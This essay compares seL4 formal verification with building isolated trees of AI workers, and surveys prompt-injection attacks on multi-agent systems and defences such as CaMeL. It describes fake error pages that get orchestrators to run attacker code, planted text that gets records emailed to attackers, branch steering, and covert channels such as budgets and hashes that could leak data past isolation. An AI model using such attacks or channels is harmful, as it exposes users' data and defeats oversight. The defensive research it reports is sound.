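The code of *x* does not appear in either theorem, so the same limits apply whether the component is a calculator or a hostile copy of Linux. Similarly, the "for every *W*" in node 2's isolation guarantee lets the workers be arbitrary functions.

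The theorems exclude some components. A policy is well formed for *x* only if *x* does not have complete control over any other component, because otherwise *x* could make that component act for *x*. The rules treat a Grant connection as giving the sender and receiver complete control over each other, because a sender that can put capabilities into a receiver's list may later be able to remove some. Two components with a Grant connection must therefore share one label, and the theorems treat them as a single component.

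If a component has too much authority to meet these conditions, its designer has to examine its code and show that it doesn't abuse that authority.

### The secure access controller

The secure access controller, a device designed for defence networks, shows how the two kinds of component work together. *Towards proving security in the presence of large untrusted components* (Andronick, Greenaway and Elphinstone, 2010) describes its use by a person who has one terminal and needs to use several classified networks, one at a time. The controller connects the terminal to the chosen network and must prevent data on one network from reaching another. Its designers assumed that the networks were malicious and would collude.

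The device needs network drivers, routing code and a web page where the user can choose a network. Verifying all of that was far beyond the methods of the time, so the designers left most of it untrusted. In the version with two networks, A and B, one untrusted component, a copy of Linux, routes traffic between the terminal and one network. A second, also on Linux, runs the web page. A third sends out clock ticks so that the others don't need to share the timing hardware.

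Only the router manager ever has access to both networks. When the user switches from A to B, the manager does the following:

1. It deletes the running router and clears the router's memory.
2. It clears the registers and buffers of the terminal's network card, where data from A might remain.
3. It creates a new router from read-only code.
4. It gives the new router access to the terminal's network card and to B.

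Even a malicious router cannot access B while it is connected to A, and the manager destroys the router and everything it has stored before the next router starts. The manager had about 1,500 lines of code and the kernel about 7,500, so the run-time TCB was just under 9,000 lines and excluded the Linux kernel's millions of lines.

To check the design, Andronick and colleagues built a model in which each component has a "contaminated" flag. At the start, only network A's flag is set. A component that reads from a contaminated one becomes contaminated, and so does anything that a contaminated component writes to. The untrusted components may perform any operation their capabilities permit, in any order, while the manager follows a fixed list of instructions. Using the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, they proved that network B never becomes contaminated.

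The most intricate part of the proof dealt with the point in a switch just before the manager gives a new router access to B. The proof has to show that the old router is gone and that the new one has received nothing from A. The model counts any contact with A's data as a leak, just as the rule for node 2 forbids writing to it after receiving anything derived from the abstract.

This proof covered only the model. Extending it to the finished device still required showing that the kernel's specification matched the operations in the model, that the manager's code matched its list of instructions, and that the device started with the intended capabilities.

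The integrity and authority-confinement theorems helped with the first of these steps. Sewell and colleagues used the controller as their example and found that its policy was well formed for the router, the web page and the timer, but not for the manager. To analyse a run, a designer can apply the theorems until the manager is about to act, work out from the manager's code what it changes, and then apply the theorems again with a policy that fits the new connections. Sewell and colleagues left confidentiality and the initial set-up for future work. None of these papers proves that the manager's code is correct, so the 9,000 lines are the code that needs verification, and only the kernel's share has a proof.

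### What a program can learn

Integrity limits what a program can change, while confidentiality limits what it can find out. For the second property, Murray and colleagues divided the system into partitions, each containing one or more programs and their memory. They derived a graph of permitted information flows from the access policy, and proved a form of noninterference that they call nonleakage:

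> For every partition *p*, every number of steps *n*, and every pair of reachable states *s* and *t*: if *s* and *t* agree on the scheduler and on every partition in sources(*n*, *s*, *p*), then they still agree on *p* after *n* steps.

Here sources(*n*, *s*, *p*) is the set of partitions that may influence *p* during those steps, including *p* itself. The test resembles swapping the abstract in the trial report, in that *p* should stay the same when everything it shouldn't depend on changes. seL4's theorem treats programs as deterministic functions of the memory and registers they can read, whereas Node 2's guarantee compares probabilities because a model's output may be random.

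The set of sources depends on the order in which partitions run. Suppose that in a tree, information may flow from node 1 to the root and from the root to node 2. Node 1 is a source for node 2 if it runs before the root writes node 2's question, but not if it runs afterwards. When node 1 is a source, the theorem does not limit how much of its answer the root may pass on to node 2.

A policy is "intransitive" if it lets information flow from the abstract to the root and from the root to node 2, but not directly from the abstract to node 2. It ensures that the abstract can influence node 2 only through the root, which is weaker than ensuring that the abstract can't influence node 2.

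Nonleakage also requires a more restricted system than integrity does. The access policy must be well formed for every component, which rules out the access controller as a whole because of its manager. The kernel must run partitions on a timetable that their behaviour can't affect. Only the timer interrupt may be on, so drivers must check their devices repeatedly instead of waiting for interrupts.

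The routes between partitions must also be permanent. The kernel deletes an object when the last capability to it disappears, and a program in another partition might notice the deletion. This channel surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. Murray and colleagues closed it by requiring that a spare copy of each relevant capability be kept where no program can reach it.

The proof also exposed a problem that could affect the specification of a context assembler. If a specification leaves a choice open, the code can use secret information to make that choice and still conform. For example, a specification might let the assembler attach the trial's tables in any order. An assembler that puts the largest table first only when the abstract reports a benefit would meet this specification but leak information about the abstract to node 2. Murray and colleagues found similar freedom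 in seL4's specification and removed it wherever programs could see the result.

The original timetable could not change while the system ran, which made the theorem hard to use in practice. In June 2026, Proofcraft, a company that maintains and extends the proofs, announced a verified version that can switch between several timetables (Proofcraft, 2026). A system can now use longer time slots while it starts up and shorter ones afterwards.

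### What the proofs take for granted

Every theorem about seL4 has assumptions, and the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the main ones:

- Assembly code: about 340 lines on ARM, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, do what they should.
- Boot code: about 1,200 lines load the kernel and put it into a valid starting state.
- Hardware: the processor behaves as the formal model predicts, and the kernel manages its caches correctly.
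- Direct memory access (DMA): devices that can read and write memory without going through the processor are absent or behave properly.
- Information channels: for confidentiality, the model includes every channel through which information could travel. The developers know that this is false, because the model leaves out timing.

DMA is a serious problem for any machine with fast network cards or other accelerators. Some processors have a unit that limits which memory each device can reach, and the access controller's design relied on one. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* states that no verified configuration takes this unit into account.

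The security theorems also depend on a correct initial configuration. If the access controller's router starts with capabilities to both networks, the kernel will enforce that bad policy. On one ARMv7 platform, a verified program can set up the system from a written description of its capabilities. This removes errors in carrying out the description, but the description itself can still be wrong.

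Experience suggests that these assumptions deserve more attention than the theorems. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since the proof was completed in 2009. Over the same period, developers have found small defects in every kind of unverified code, including boot code.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes two faults that affected verified configurations. On some 32-bit Arm systems, a program with certain capabilities could crash the machine by requesting cache maintenance on memory that was no longer in use. In the other fault, the kernel failed to save and restore a processor register properly when it switched between threads, so one virtual machine could, with precise timing, overwrite another's value.

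That second fault affected 64-bit Arm, where Proofcraft had completed the integrity proof in 2025. The theorem was still valid because it assumes the switching code is correct. In describing the later work on confidentiality for the same architecture, Barry (2026) notes that register contents can persist between switches and that the proofs needed new techniques to handle this.

For seL4 17.0.0, the developers audited the parts of verified configurations that the proofs don't cover. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting some of the problems fixed in that release. Anyone who proves a context assembler correct should likewise look for faults where the verified code depends on something outside the proof.

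The specification may also differ from what programmers expect. They read seL4's reference manual, but Sison explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that nobody has yet proved that the specification matches the manual's description of the system calls. Calls that wait for another program are especially hard to verify because any number of unrelated events can happen before they finish. Sison reports that proofs for some important cases are almost complete.

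### Time protection

The confidentiality theorem covers information stored in memory and registers, but one program can also signal to another by changing how fast the other runs. Suppose two programs share a cache, which holds recently used data for quick access, but no memory. They can communicate without breaking any access rule. The first program can fill the cache with its own data to slow the second program's reads, and the second can interpret slow reads as a 1 and normal speed as a 0.

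The researchers' remedy is time protection, in which the kernel either gives each program its own part of a shared component or resets that component before the next program runs. The kernel can divide large caches but usually not the small ones inside a processor core, so it has to clear those. Clearing takes a variable amount of time, so the kernel must then wait until a fixed moment before it starts the next program.

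Qian Ge's tests, published in 2019, showed that time protection could work but that common processors lacked some of the necessary support. Neither the x86 nor the Arm machines tested could clear every relevant component. Researchers at UNSW Sydney and ETH Zürich have since produced a RISC-V prototype with the missing features. On the prototype, one instruction clears the state inside a core and waits until a set time. Software can also divide the large cache into parts of different sizes and clear them separately.

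The proof that seL4 enforces time protection on such hardware is still in progress. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, June 2026) describes remaining obstacles. Until the proof is finished, a designer has to use other means to assess timing channels, including those that arise when several workers use one inference server.

### Which platforms have which proofs

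The strength of the evidence depends on the processor. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's list of configurations with later announcements. A dash means that these sources report no completed proof.

| Platform | C code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code matches C code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMv7 (32-bit) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RISC-V (64-bit) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
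| Arm (64-bit) | Yes | Yes, 2025 | Yes, August 2026 | – |
| x86 (64-bit) | Yes | – | – | – |
| RISC-V with real-time extensions | Yes, June 2026 | – | – | – |

Each entry applies to particular settings on particular hardware. The ARMv7 row, for instance, describes one configuration of one board. Other ARMv7 configurations have at most the first proof, and the one with real-time extensions doesn't have that proof yet. No verified configuration runs one kernel across several processor cores. Proofcraft is extending the proofs to a setup where each core runs its own copy of seL4.

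A typical server for large language models has many cores and accelerator cards that use DMA, so the existing proofs would not cover it even if its software ran on seL4. The proofs are more useful to a tree's designer as an example of how to divide a system and state what each part must do.

### From a kernel to a tree

Most parts of an seL4 system have a counterpart in a question-decomposition tree, but some matches are much closer than others.

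| seL4 system | Tree | How well the comparison holds |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted program | Worker | Well: either may do anything its access permits |
| Kernel | Context assembler and the permission checks on tools | Well, if fixed code does the work |
| Capability | Entry in a worker's list of readable material | Well, if workers can't edit the list |
| Endpoint | Route for a question or answer | Well for delivery, badly for the message's effect |
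| Shared memory page | Memory store | Well, if each worker's read and write access is explicit |
| Fixed timetable | Order in which the router asks questions | Only if the answers don't affect the order |
| New copy of the Linux router | New model call | Well for a model, badly for a person, who remembers |
| Router manager | Router | Only if the router needn't understand the answers |
| User's terminal | Root worker | Closely, including the danger |
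| Initial configuration | Operators' settings | Well: both must be right from the start |
| Processor | Inference server | Same role, but with much more to go wrong |

The main difficulty is in the row for endpoints. A kernel can move bytes without interpreting them. The integrity theorem allows a sender to send any message to a receiver that is waiting for one, and the receiver's own code then determines what happens. In a conventional program, that code exists before the message arrives, so a message such as a clock tick won't turn a web server into a different program unless the server has a bug.

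A language model's behaviour depends heavily on the text it has just received. A tree relies on this, because node 3 can't compare the claim with the result unless the two answers affect its behaviour. Suppose node 1 writes, "The abstract claims a 30% reduction. The statisticians have confirmed this, so any discrepancy is a typing error." The message takes a permitted route and changes only node 3's context. Node 3 might therefore approve a misleading abstract even if the tree perfectly enforces its version of the integrity theorem.

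seL4's rules for a well-formed policy suggest how far this problem could extend. They exclude a component that can make another act on its behalf, and persuasive text may give one worker that kind of control over another. A cautious designer might therefore treat every message as complete control. As with Grant, the sender and receiver would then have to share a label. The root exchanges messages with all the nodes, so the whole tree would end up with one label, and the theorem would no longer separate anything inside it.

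The designer can avoid this by using the machinery only to control access. Node 1 may still lead node 3 to a false conclusion, but it can't add a document to node 3's list or give it another tool. If node 3 can only write a verdict, the most harm it can do directly is to write a wrong one.

The user's terminal in the access controller presents the same problem as the root. It receives data from A and can later send data to B, so a user could copy a secret from A to B even if the router manager and kernel worked perfectly. Andronick and colleagues assumed that the terminal would not leak data this way. A tree's designer makes a similar assumption if the root reads node 1's answer before it writes node 2's question.

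The router manager avoids the problem because it doesn't have to interpret the traffic. When instructed to switch, it runs a short, fixed procedure, so 1,500 lines are enough. A router in a tree can be just as simple if the designer chooses all the questions in advance. If the router has to choose the next question based on an earlier answer, it needs access to that answer and the ability to act on its meaning.

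## The router and who decides which questions are asked

When the root of the trial-report tree needs the tables read, it sends the router a request. The router picks a worker, schedules it, starts the call and returns the answer. Even if the router never opens a document, the abstract can still influence node 2, because each of the router's choices can depend on node 1's output.

| Step | How the abstract could influence node 2 |
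|---|---|
| Receive a request | The root has read the claim and hints at it in the question |
| Pick a worker | Node 1 reports a large benefit, so the router picks a worker whose instructions tell it to be sceptical |
| Fix the order | Node 2 runs after node 1 and receives a history of earlier steps |
| Start the call | The router skips node 2 for some abstracts, or gives it a larger budget that it can see |
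| Return the answer | Node 1's answer, or an error message about it, goes to node 2 by mistake |

Picking a worker can also bring new text into the system. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents from different providers call one another, each agent has a card describing it. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) treats these cards as untrusted, because an orchestrator reads them before it calls any agent, and a malicious card can change which agent the orchestrator picks.

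Even a model's displayed name can affect routing. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a test run in which the experimenters had reversed the quality labels on the available models. The orchestrator handed an entire disk clean-up to a worker labelled as a frontier model. That worker ran a booby-trapped script, and the orchestrator accepted its report without getting a second opinion. For node 2, the router needs a worker that hasn't read the abstract, and a label or card is poor evidence of that.

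### Documents that redirect an orchestrator

In many agent systems, the router is a model that reads each answer before choosing the next step, so a document that influences an answer can also influence the routing. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, measured how often a hostile web page could exploit this. They tested three open-source frameworks (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT) with models from 2024.

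The page imitated an error report. An orchestrator has to respond to real errors, and it often responded to the false one by getting the attacker's program to run. The attack's average success rate across models ranged from 45% to 64%, depending on the framework and the type of orchestrator. Earlier attacks, which plant an instruction aimed at a single agent, almost never worked on the same systems.

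Caution by individual agents didn't reliably help. In one run, a coding agent refused to write harmful code. A file-reading agent then wrote some, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it.

Access controls did not solve the problem either. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) planted text in the public part of a staff database. When a user with access to the private part asked an innocent question, the planted text led the database agent to fetch private records. The agent's answer then led the orchestrator to have another agent email those records to the attacker. Of the five models tested, only Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack.

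Newer models resist standard attacks much better. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models with no protection beyond the models' own training. Attacks succeeded 36% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 25% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. They warn that this result doesn't show GPT-5.5 is immune to all attacks, since large-scale tests with adaptive attackers have found some successful attacks on every frontier model evaluated.

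A mild form of this problem can occur without an attacker, for example when a root that has read the claim sends node 2 a leading question. Resistance to hostile instructions won't prevent this, because the root is following its normal instructions.

### A fixed program

The simplest remedy is to take the decisions away from the model. The designer writes the three questions in advance, and a short program sends them in a set order. The program attaches the tables to node 2's question and both earlier answers to node 3's question.

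Running the workers in a fixed order is not enough to stop an attack. AutoGen has a "round-robin" mode in which agents take turns in a fixed sequence, and Triedman and colleagues' web page attack succeeded in this mode 58% of the time, about as often as against AutoGen's model-based orchestrators. Each agent could still see part of the others' history and act on it. The program therefore has to fix what each worker reads as well as when it runs, and node 2's template must have no blank for an earlier answer.

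A subtler leak arises if the program runs node 1 first and stops when its answer isn't in the required format. A malicious node 1 could return a badly formatted answer whenever the abstract reports a benefit, so node 2 would run only for the other abstracts. This breaks the isolation guarantee, which counts node 2 not being called as one of the possible outcomes. The program can avoid the problem by running node 2 first.

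With those precautions, this design passes the test for every set of workers. The TCB for node 2's isolation includes the program but no models. However, somebody has to write a new program for each new kind of question.

### CaMeL: a model writes the program

A model can write that program if it hasn't yet seen any untrusted material. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is based on this idea. Prompt injection is an attack in which a model follows instructions planted in something it reads. CaMeL builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to split an agent into two models, one that can act and one that reads untrusted text.

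Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a small example in which an agent finds Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends Bob the time of a meeting. CaMeL would handle it as follows:

1. The planning model reads the user's request, but none of the chat messages. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python that reads the channel, extracts the address and sends the message.
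2. An interpreter runs the program. It fetches the chat messages and stores them in a variable without showing them to the planner.
3. The interpreter passes the messages to a quarantined model, which has no tools. This model returns an address, which the interpreter also stores.
4. Before each tool call, a policy function checks where the values came from and who may read them. It then allows or refuses the call.

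If a chat message contains an instruction to forward the whole channel to a stranger, it doesn't change the sequence of actions, because the program has no step that does this. The message might still cause the quarantined model to return the stranger's address as Bob's. CaMeL therefore needs the policies, one of which could block sending anything to an address taken from an untrusted source.

CaMeL's central property is control-flow integrity, which means that only the user's request and other trusted information determine the plan. Untrusted data can select a branch already in the plan but can't add a new one.

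#### Is the planner trusted?

In the trial-report tree, the planner doesn't read the abstract, so swapping the abstract doesn't change the distribution of plans. But the test lets the planner be any function at all, and it could write this:

```
claim = node1(abstract)
if reports_benefit(claim):
    node2("Do the tables confirm the benefit?", tables)
else:
    node2("What do the tables show?", tables)
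```

The program is the same for every abstract, but node 2's question depends on what the abstract claims. The plan satisfies control-flow integrity but breaks the isolation guarantee. The planner therefore has to be trusted unless another part reliably blocks such plans.

Attackers can exploit such branches too. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. They put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, and the agent clicked it because the plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices. They call this "branch steering", and some versions defeated the extra checks they tried.

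In the extreme case, a plan can return full control to the data. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without its policies, one task was to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The planner wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose the agent's actions.

CaMeL's policies could in principle block the leaking plan. The designer would mark the abstract as readable only by nodes 1 and 3, and the interpreter would not send node 2 anything derived from it. However, the interpreter fails to track some dependencies, as the earlier bank balance example showed.

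Garby and colleagues' own language tracks these dependencies properly. Its "endorse" command relabels untrusted data as trusted, but they prove that it can't make secret data public. If the designer labels the abstract as secret and node 2's context as public, then whatever the planner does, it can't leak the abstract into that context, except possibly through whether the program finishes.

No interpreter can protect node 2 from the user's request, which CaMeL treats as trusted. If a user types "Check whether the 30% reduction is real", the planner receives the claim and may repeat it in node 2's question.

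#### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL checks its policies against one tool call at a time, while the program runs. The policies can't naturally express a rule about the whole run, such as "close every ticket you open", and CaMeL may detect a problem only after much of the work is done.

CaMeLoT adds a check before the program starts. It converts the program into a finite-state machine, which represents every path the program could take, and a standard tool called a model checker tests each path against rules written in temporal logic. A designer could use it to require that a plan call node 2 before it opens the abstract:

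> A[ ¬open_abstract U call_node2 ]

The check requires that the program never open the abstract before calling node 2, on any path. The leaking plan above fails. If a plan passes and nothing else exposes the abstract earlier, node 2's question can't depend on the abstract, regardless of the planner's behavior. The planner is then no longer in the TCB, but the checker is, along with the interpreter.

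This check may reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops. When it rejects a plan, it sends the planner a description of the path that broke the rule so the planner can repair the plan. These retries can't leak anything about the abstract because the program hasn't opened it yet.

#### Many planners in one tree

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, whereas a tree may have a planner at every level. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents: an orchestrator, a database agent and a messaging agent. They asked it to send a colleague a summary of some job applications, and hid an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

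The instruction didn't change the plans of the first two agents. But the orchestrator's program pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's planner read the hidden instruction and added the email. The system failed even though each agent had followed CaMeL's rules.

The paper also proves that any tree of two or more such agents has this weakness if at least one tool returns untrusted data and the agents can pass on what they read.

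The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each request into an instruction, which the next planner reads, and a set of variables, which the planner can use without reading. The variables work much like Ought's pointers. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across the five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no protection, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

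Multi-CaMeL still allows a program to choose between two instructions based on untrusted data, so it wouldn't stop the leaking plan on its own. It also inherits the gaps in CaMeL's tracking.

### Recursive language models: deciding step by step

The third design lets a model read some results before it decides what to ask next. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) uses this design to handle inputs far longer than a model can read at once.

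The system stores the input as a variable in a Python environment. The root model first receives only the input's length, a short extract from its beginning, and instructions for reading the rest. It writes code to search the input, cut it into pieces and call another model on each piece, perhaps thousands of times in a loop. The root model then receives the start of the code's printed output and writes more code. The results of earlier calls stay in variables, and the process ends when the code sets a variable holding the final answer.

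Letting the root divide up a task step by step can work extremely well. One test required comparing nearly every pair of entries in a long list. GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100, but it scored 58 when its code could call GPT-5-mini, and 76 when calls could be nested three deep. The root often recovered from a poor first attempt at dividing up the task, which it couldn't have done if it had written the whole program in one step. But deeper nesting did not always help. Qwen3-Coder made more coding errors than GPT-5, and nested calls spread those errors.

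The root is trusted by default to keep node 2 isolated. A trial report usually begins with its title and abstract, so even the opening extract might reveal the claim. Cutting that extract wouldn't be enough, because the root can write code that copies part of the abstract into node 2's question without displaying it. Zhang and colleagues limit what the root sees to save space and leave guardrails to future work.

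Two later papers define the separation between calls more precisely. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), the model writes special markers to open a call and to return an answer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the calls as a stack of frames, where the running model reads only the top frame. A child call therefore can't read its parent's working, but the parent still writes the child's question.

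To take the root out of the TCB, the designer has to limit what its code can reach. The system could first start an environment that contains only the tables, then load the abstract elsewhere after node 2 has finished. The root could write any code in the first environment, but the sandbox would have to stop that code from opening other files, using the network or reaching another environment. The function that starts calls would also have to add nothing to them. The TCB would then include the sandbox and the call function, but not the model.

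Another option is to apply the strict rule from the discussion of monitors, under which the root can never again call node 2 once it has read anything derived from the abstract. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proves a similar result for agents, that permanently removing the vulnerable tools at the first untrusted read stops a certain class of attacks. That proof assumes a trusted planner, but node 2's guarantee doesn't need one, because even an arbitrary root has nothing to leak before that first read.

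### What a plan fixed in advance costs

Tests of CaMeL in 2026 mostly found strong protection at a considerable cost in completed work:

- In Garby and colleagues' banking tests, mentioned earlier, CaMeL with GPT-5.2 completed 67% of tasks with its policies off and 38% with them on.
- *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, ran an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, chat, banking and travel tasks. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for SecureClaw.
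- *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) generated new attacks and found that 2.5% succeeded against CaMeL, compared with 17.5% against an undefended agent. CaMeL completed 27.5% of the tasks.
- Peters-Gill and colleagues used a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks and turned the policies off. Running each agent under CaMeL reduced completion by 22 percentage points on average, but by only 13 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL cost about 3 points more on average.

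These figures are hard to compare because the models, policies and tasks differ. The last result suggests that better planners lose less, although even the strongest lost a good deal.

Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most failures to committing to a plan before seeing any data. Sometimes an extra step became necessary only after a tool returned its result. Other times, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested dates, so it returned data for different ones, and the remaining steps still ran as planned. A fixed plan for the trial report could fail in the same way if node 2 couldn't find the main outcome and reported a different one.

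A planner can compensate by preparing for more possibilities. Foerster and colleagues' plans for operating a computer averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo, and about half of each plan never ran. Their system kept up to 57% of a frontier model's performance with five attempts at each task, but 28% with one. They also tested Fides, which calls the planner after every step but hides the tools' output from it. Fides did about as well over five attempts but used roughly 30 times as many tokens (units of text) as an unprotected agent, while their version of CaMeL used about twice as many.

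Rehearsal is another way to improve a plan. Garby and colleagues' agent first runs its program in a simulated world, where it can fail and try again without learning anything from real data. It runs the program in the real world only after the program works in the simulation.

The trial-report tree can avoid much of the drawback, because the guarantee allows the plan for node 2 to depend on the tables. The designer can give node 2's branch its own router, which reads the tables and node 2's answers and can ask any number of follow-up questions. The guarantee holds whatever models the branch uses, as long as nothing derived from the abstract enters it.

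The tree can no longer use the abstract to guide the reading of the tables. Suppose the abstract claims that a drug helped patients over 65, and the tables report eight outcomes for different groups of patients. The root cannot direct node 2 to the relevant result, so node 2 has to report all eight and leave node 3 to find the right one, which takes longer and gives node 3 more chances to make a mistake.

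A compromise is to let the root choose one of eight prepared questions. A choice among *n* options can carry at most log₂ *n* bits, so this choice can carry at most three. Garby and colleagues use the same reasoning when they allow an agent to trust a label chosen from a short list. The three-bit limit stops the root from passing on the abstract's wording or the exact size of the claimed effect. It doesn't restore the unconditional guarantee, because a single bit can still reveal to node 2 whether the abstract claims a benefit.

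## The context assembler and what each worker reads

Once the router has picked a question and a worker, the context assembler builds the text that the worker reads. Node 2's context can draw on five sources:

| Piece | Where it comes from | How the abstract could affect it |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The designer, plus settings and project files | Somebody has written the trial's main finding in a project file |
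| Question | The root | The root hints at the claim |
| Quoted material | Code or a model that cuts the tables out of the report | The cut takes in part of the abstract |
| Earlier answers | Other workers | The assembler attaches node 1's answer |
| Retrieved items | Tools that node 2 calls | A search returns the abstract |

Retrieved items arrive after node 2 has started work. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop inside a typical agent. A program sends the model the conversation so far, the model returns a tool call, and the program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the updated conversation back. Node 2's context therefore grows with every turn, and the assembler includes the code that adds tool results as well as the code that wrote the opening prompt.

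Anderson's "always invoked" means that all text reaches a worker through the assembler, including text that a designer might not think of as material. If a tool fails and its error message lists the files in the folder, a file name like "abstract_30_percent_reduction.txt" exposes node 2 to the claim.

Earlier answers are the piece designers most often add on purpose. Ought's *Amplification Revisited*, a tutorial chapter, switches from asking subquestions in parallel to asking them in sequence, so that later subquestions can depend on earlier answers. This is sensible for most questions but wrong for node 2.

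### Meta-execution

Paul Christiano's meta-execution is an early design in which the machinery controls almost everything a worker sees. It aims to combine copies of an agent, A, that competently pursues some values into a more capable and robust agent with the same values. The machinery sends the copies a long series of small questions of the form "what should happen next?", so no copy makes a whole decision.

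Everything a copy reads is a message, which consists of text and pointers to other messages or to agents. A large object, such as a book, becomes a tree of messages. A copy starts with only the top message in view, where each pointer appears as a placeholder such as [red]. It can then do four things:

- look at the message behind a pointer
- create a new agent and receive a pointer to it
- send a message to an agent and see the reply
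- finish by replying to whoever asked

The final reply is also a message, so the machine has to turn it into an action with more questions, such as "What is the first character of the string?" These can be as simple as yes-or-no questions, which the machine repeats if the reply is neither "yes" nor "no".

Messages and agents never change. A copy that asks for a sorted version of the list [purple] gets a pointer to a new list, and [purple] stays as it was. When an agent, A, answers a question, the machine keeps the original A and also creates A′, which remembers the exchange. Later questions can go to either one.

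Christiano's reason for making data immutable was that a worker who can overwrite shared data needs to know how every other part of the program uses it. If the data can't change, the worker only has to give a helpful answer. Immutability also helps with isolation, since nothing node 1 writes can alter a message that node 2 already holds. But the designer still has to send node 2's question to a copy that hasn't read the abstract, because a copy like A′ would remember it.

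Pointers also make a context larger than it looks. Node 2 can follow a pointer to a message, then follow the pointers in that message, and so on. For a message *m*, the material within reach is:

> reach(*m*) = {*m*} ∪ reach(*m₁*) ∪ … ∪ reach(*mₖ*), where *m₁*, …, *mₖ* are the messages that *m* points to

If the root gives node 2 a pointer to the whole report, node 2 can open the abstract, so the abstract counts as part of its context even if node 2 never reads it. The assembler must check everything a node can open, not only the text it is shown.

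Each copy also has a budget of operations, and the first might start with 10⁹. Looking at a message or sending one uses one operation, and the sender must give the recipient part of its own budget. The recipient can return whatever it doesn't use. A copy with nothing left must reply at once, though it may reply with an error message to request more.

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes meta-execution as a level of indirection. Instead of one worker reading a question and choosing the next step, a tree of workers is asked "What action should we take in context #1?" The original question is hidden behind #1, perhaps split into words and letters. If reading the whole question would make a worker malfunction, the tree may be able to analyse it safely in pieces. This was part of Christiano's hope that decomposition could keep workers from being misled. Meta-execution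 doesn't isolate node 2, because workers who read the abstract in pieces can still pass the claim on.

### A root that holds only pointers

In the trial-report tree, pointers can take the root out of the TCB without fixing the questions in advance. Let #1 point to the abstract and #2 to the tables:

1. The assembler shows the root the request "Check whether #1 agrees with #2."
2. The root asks node 1, "What does #1 claim?" and gets back #3, an unopened pointer to the answer.
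3. The root asks node 2, "What result does #2 show?" and gets back #4.
4. The root asks node 3, "Does #4 support #3?"

When the root writes to node 2, it has read the same text whatever the abstract says, so the distribution of its questions can't depend on the abstract. For this to hold even with a malicious root, the assembler must refuse to open #1 or #3 for the root until the root has sent node 2's question. It must also refuse to let node 2 open anything that leads to #1 or #3, even if the root attaches a pointer to one of them.

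Meta-execution as Christiano described it doesn't have these rules. A copy may open any pointer it holds, and it sees the reply to a message as soon as the reply arrives. The root would therefore read node 1's answer in step 2, before questioning node 2 in step 3. That would put the root back in the TCB, because its question could then depend on the claim.

Even an unopened pointer can leak information about a message if its name depends on the message's text, so the name "#3" must be the same whatever node 1 writes. If the system named each message by a hash, a short code computed from the text, a root with a tool for computing hashes could test guesses about the answer without opening it.

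Budgets can also leak information. If the root can see how many operations node 1 returns from a budget of 10⁹, that number can carry almost 30 bits (log₂ 10⁹ ≈ 29.9). A malicious node 1 could use it to report the size of the claimed effect while its written answer stays closed. Asking node 2 first would prevent this, as would hiding the number from the root until node 2's question has been sent.

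### Pointers in Ought's tools

Ought built several tools around this idea. Mosaic was a prototype web app for splitting up questions, with support for pointers. Patchwork ran from the command line, and its successor, Affable, was written in Haskell.

Ought's *Patchwork* comes closest to what the pointer-only root needs. A worker's question, notes and subquestions are open from the start, but the answers to those subquestions are locked, so the worker sees the first answer only as `$a1`. Unlocking it creates a successor context in which the text is visible and leaves the current context unchanged, so every change in what a worker can see goes through the machinery.

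A worker can also pass on an answer that doesn't exist yet. It can ask three questions in a row, putting each locked answer in the next question, and wait only when it unlocks the last answer. The root in the example could therefore set up the whole comparison before any node had answered. Patchwork would still need a rule to stop the root from unlocking `$a1` too early.

Patchwork also gives the worker `$w1`, a locked pointer to the workspace that produced the first answer. Workers can pass these pointers to each other, so any worker that receives `$w1` can inspect how another worker reached its answer. Ought also considered a "reflect" command that would return a pointer to the whole tree of workspaces. If that tree included a worker's ancestors, the worker could look up what its parent needed instead of asking.

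The "reflect" command was meant to catch mistakes that isolated workers can't see from inside a single workspace. But node 2 could also use it to find the root's workspace and follow its pointers to the abstract. A designer could safely give the command to a separate checker that runs after node 2 has finished, provided the checker's findings never lead to a second attempt by node 2.

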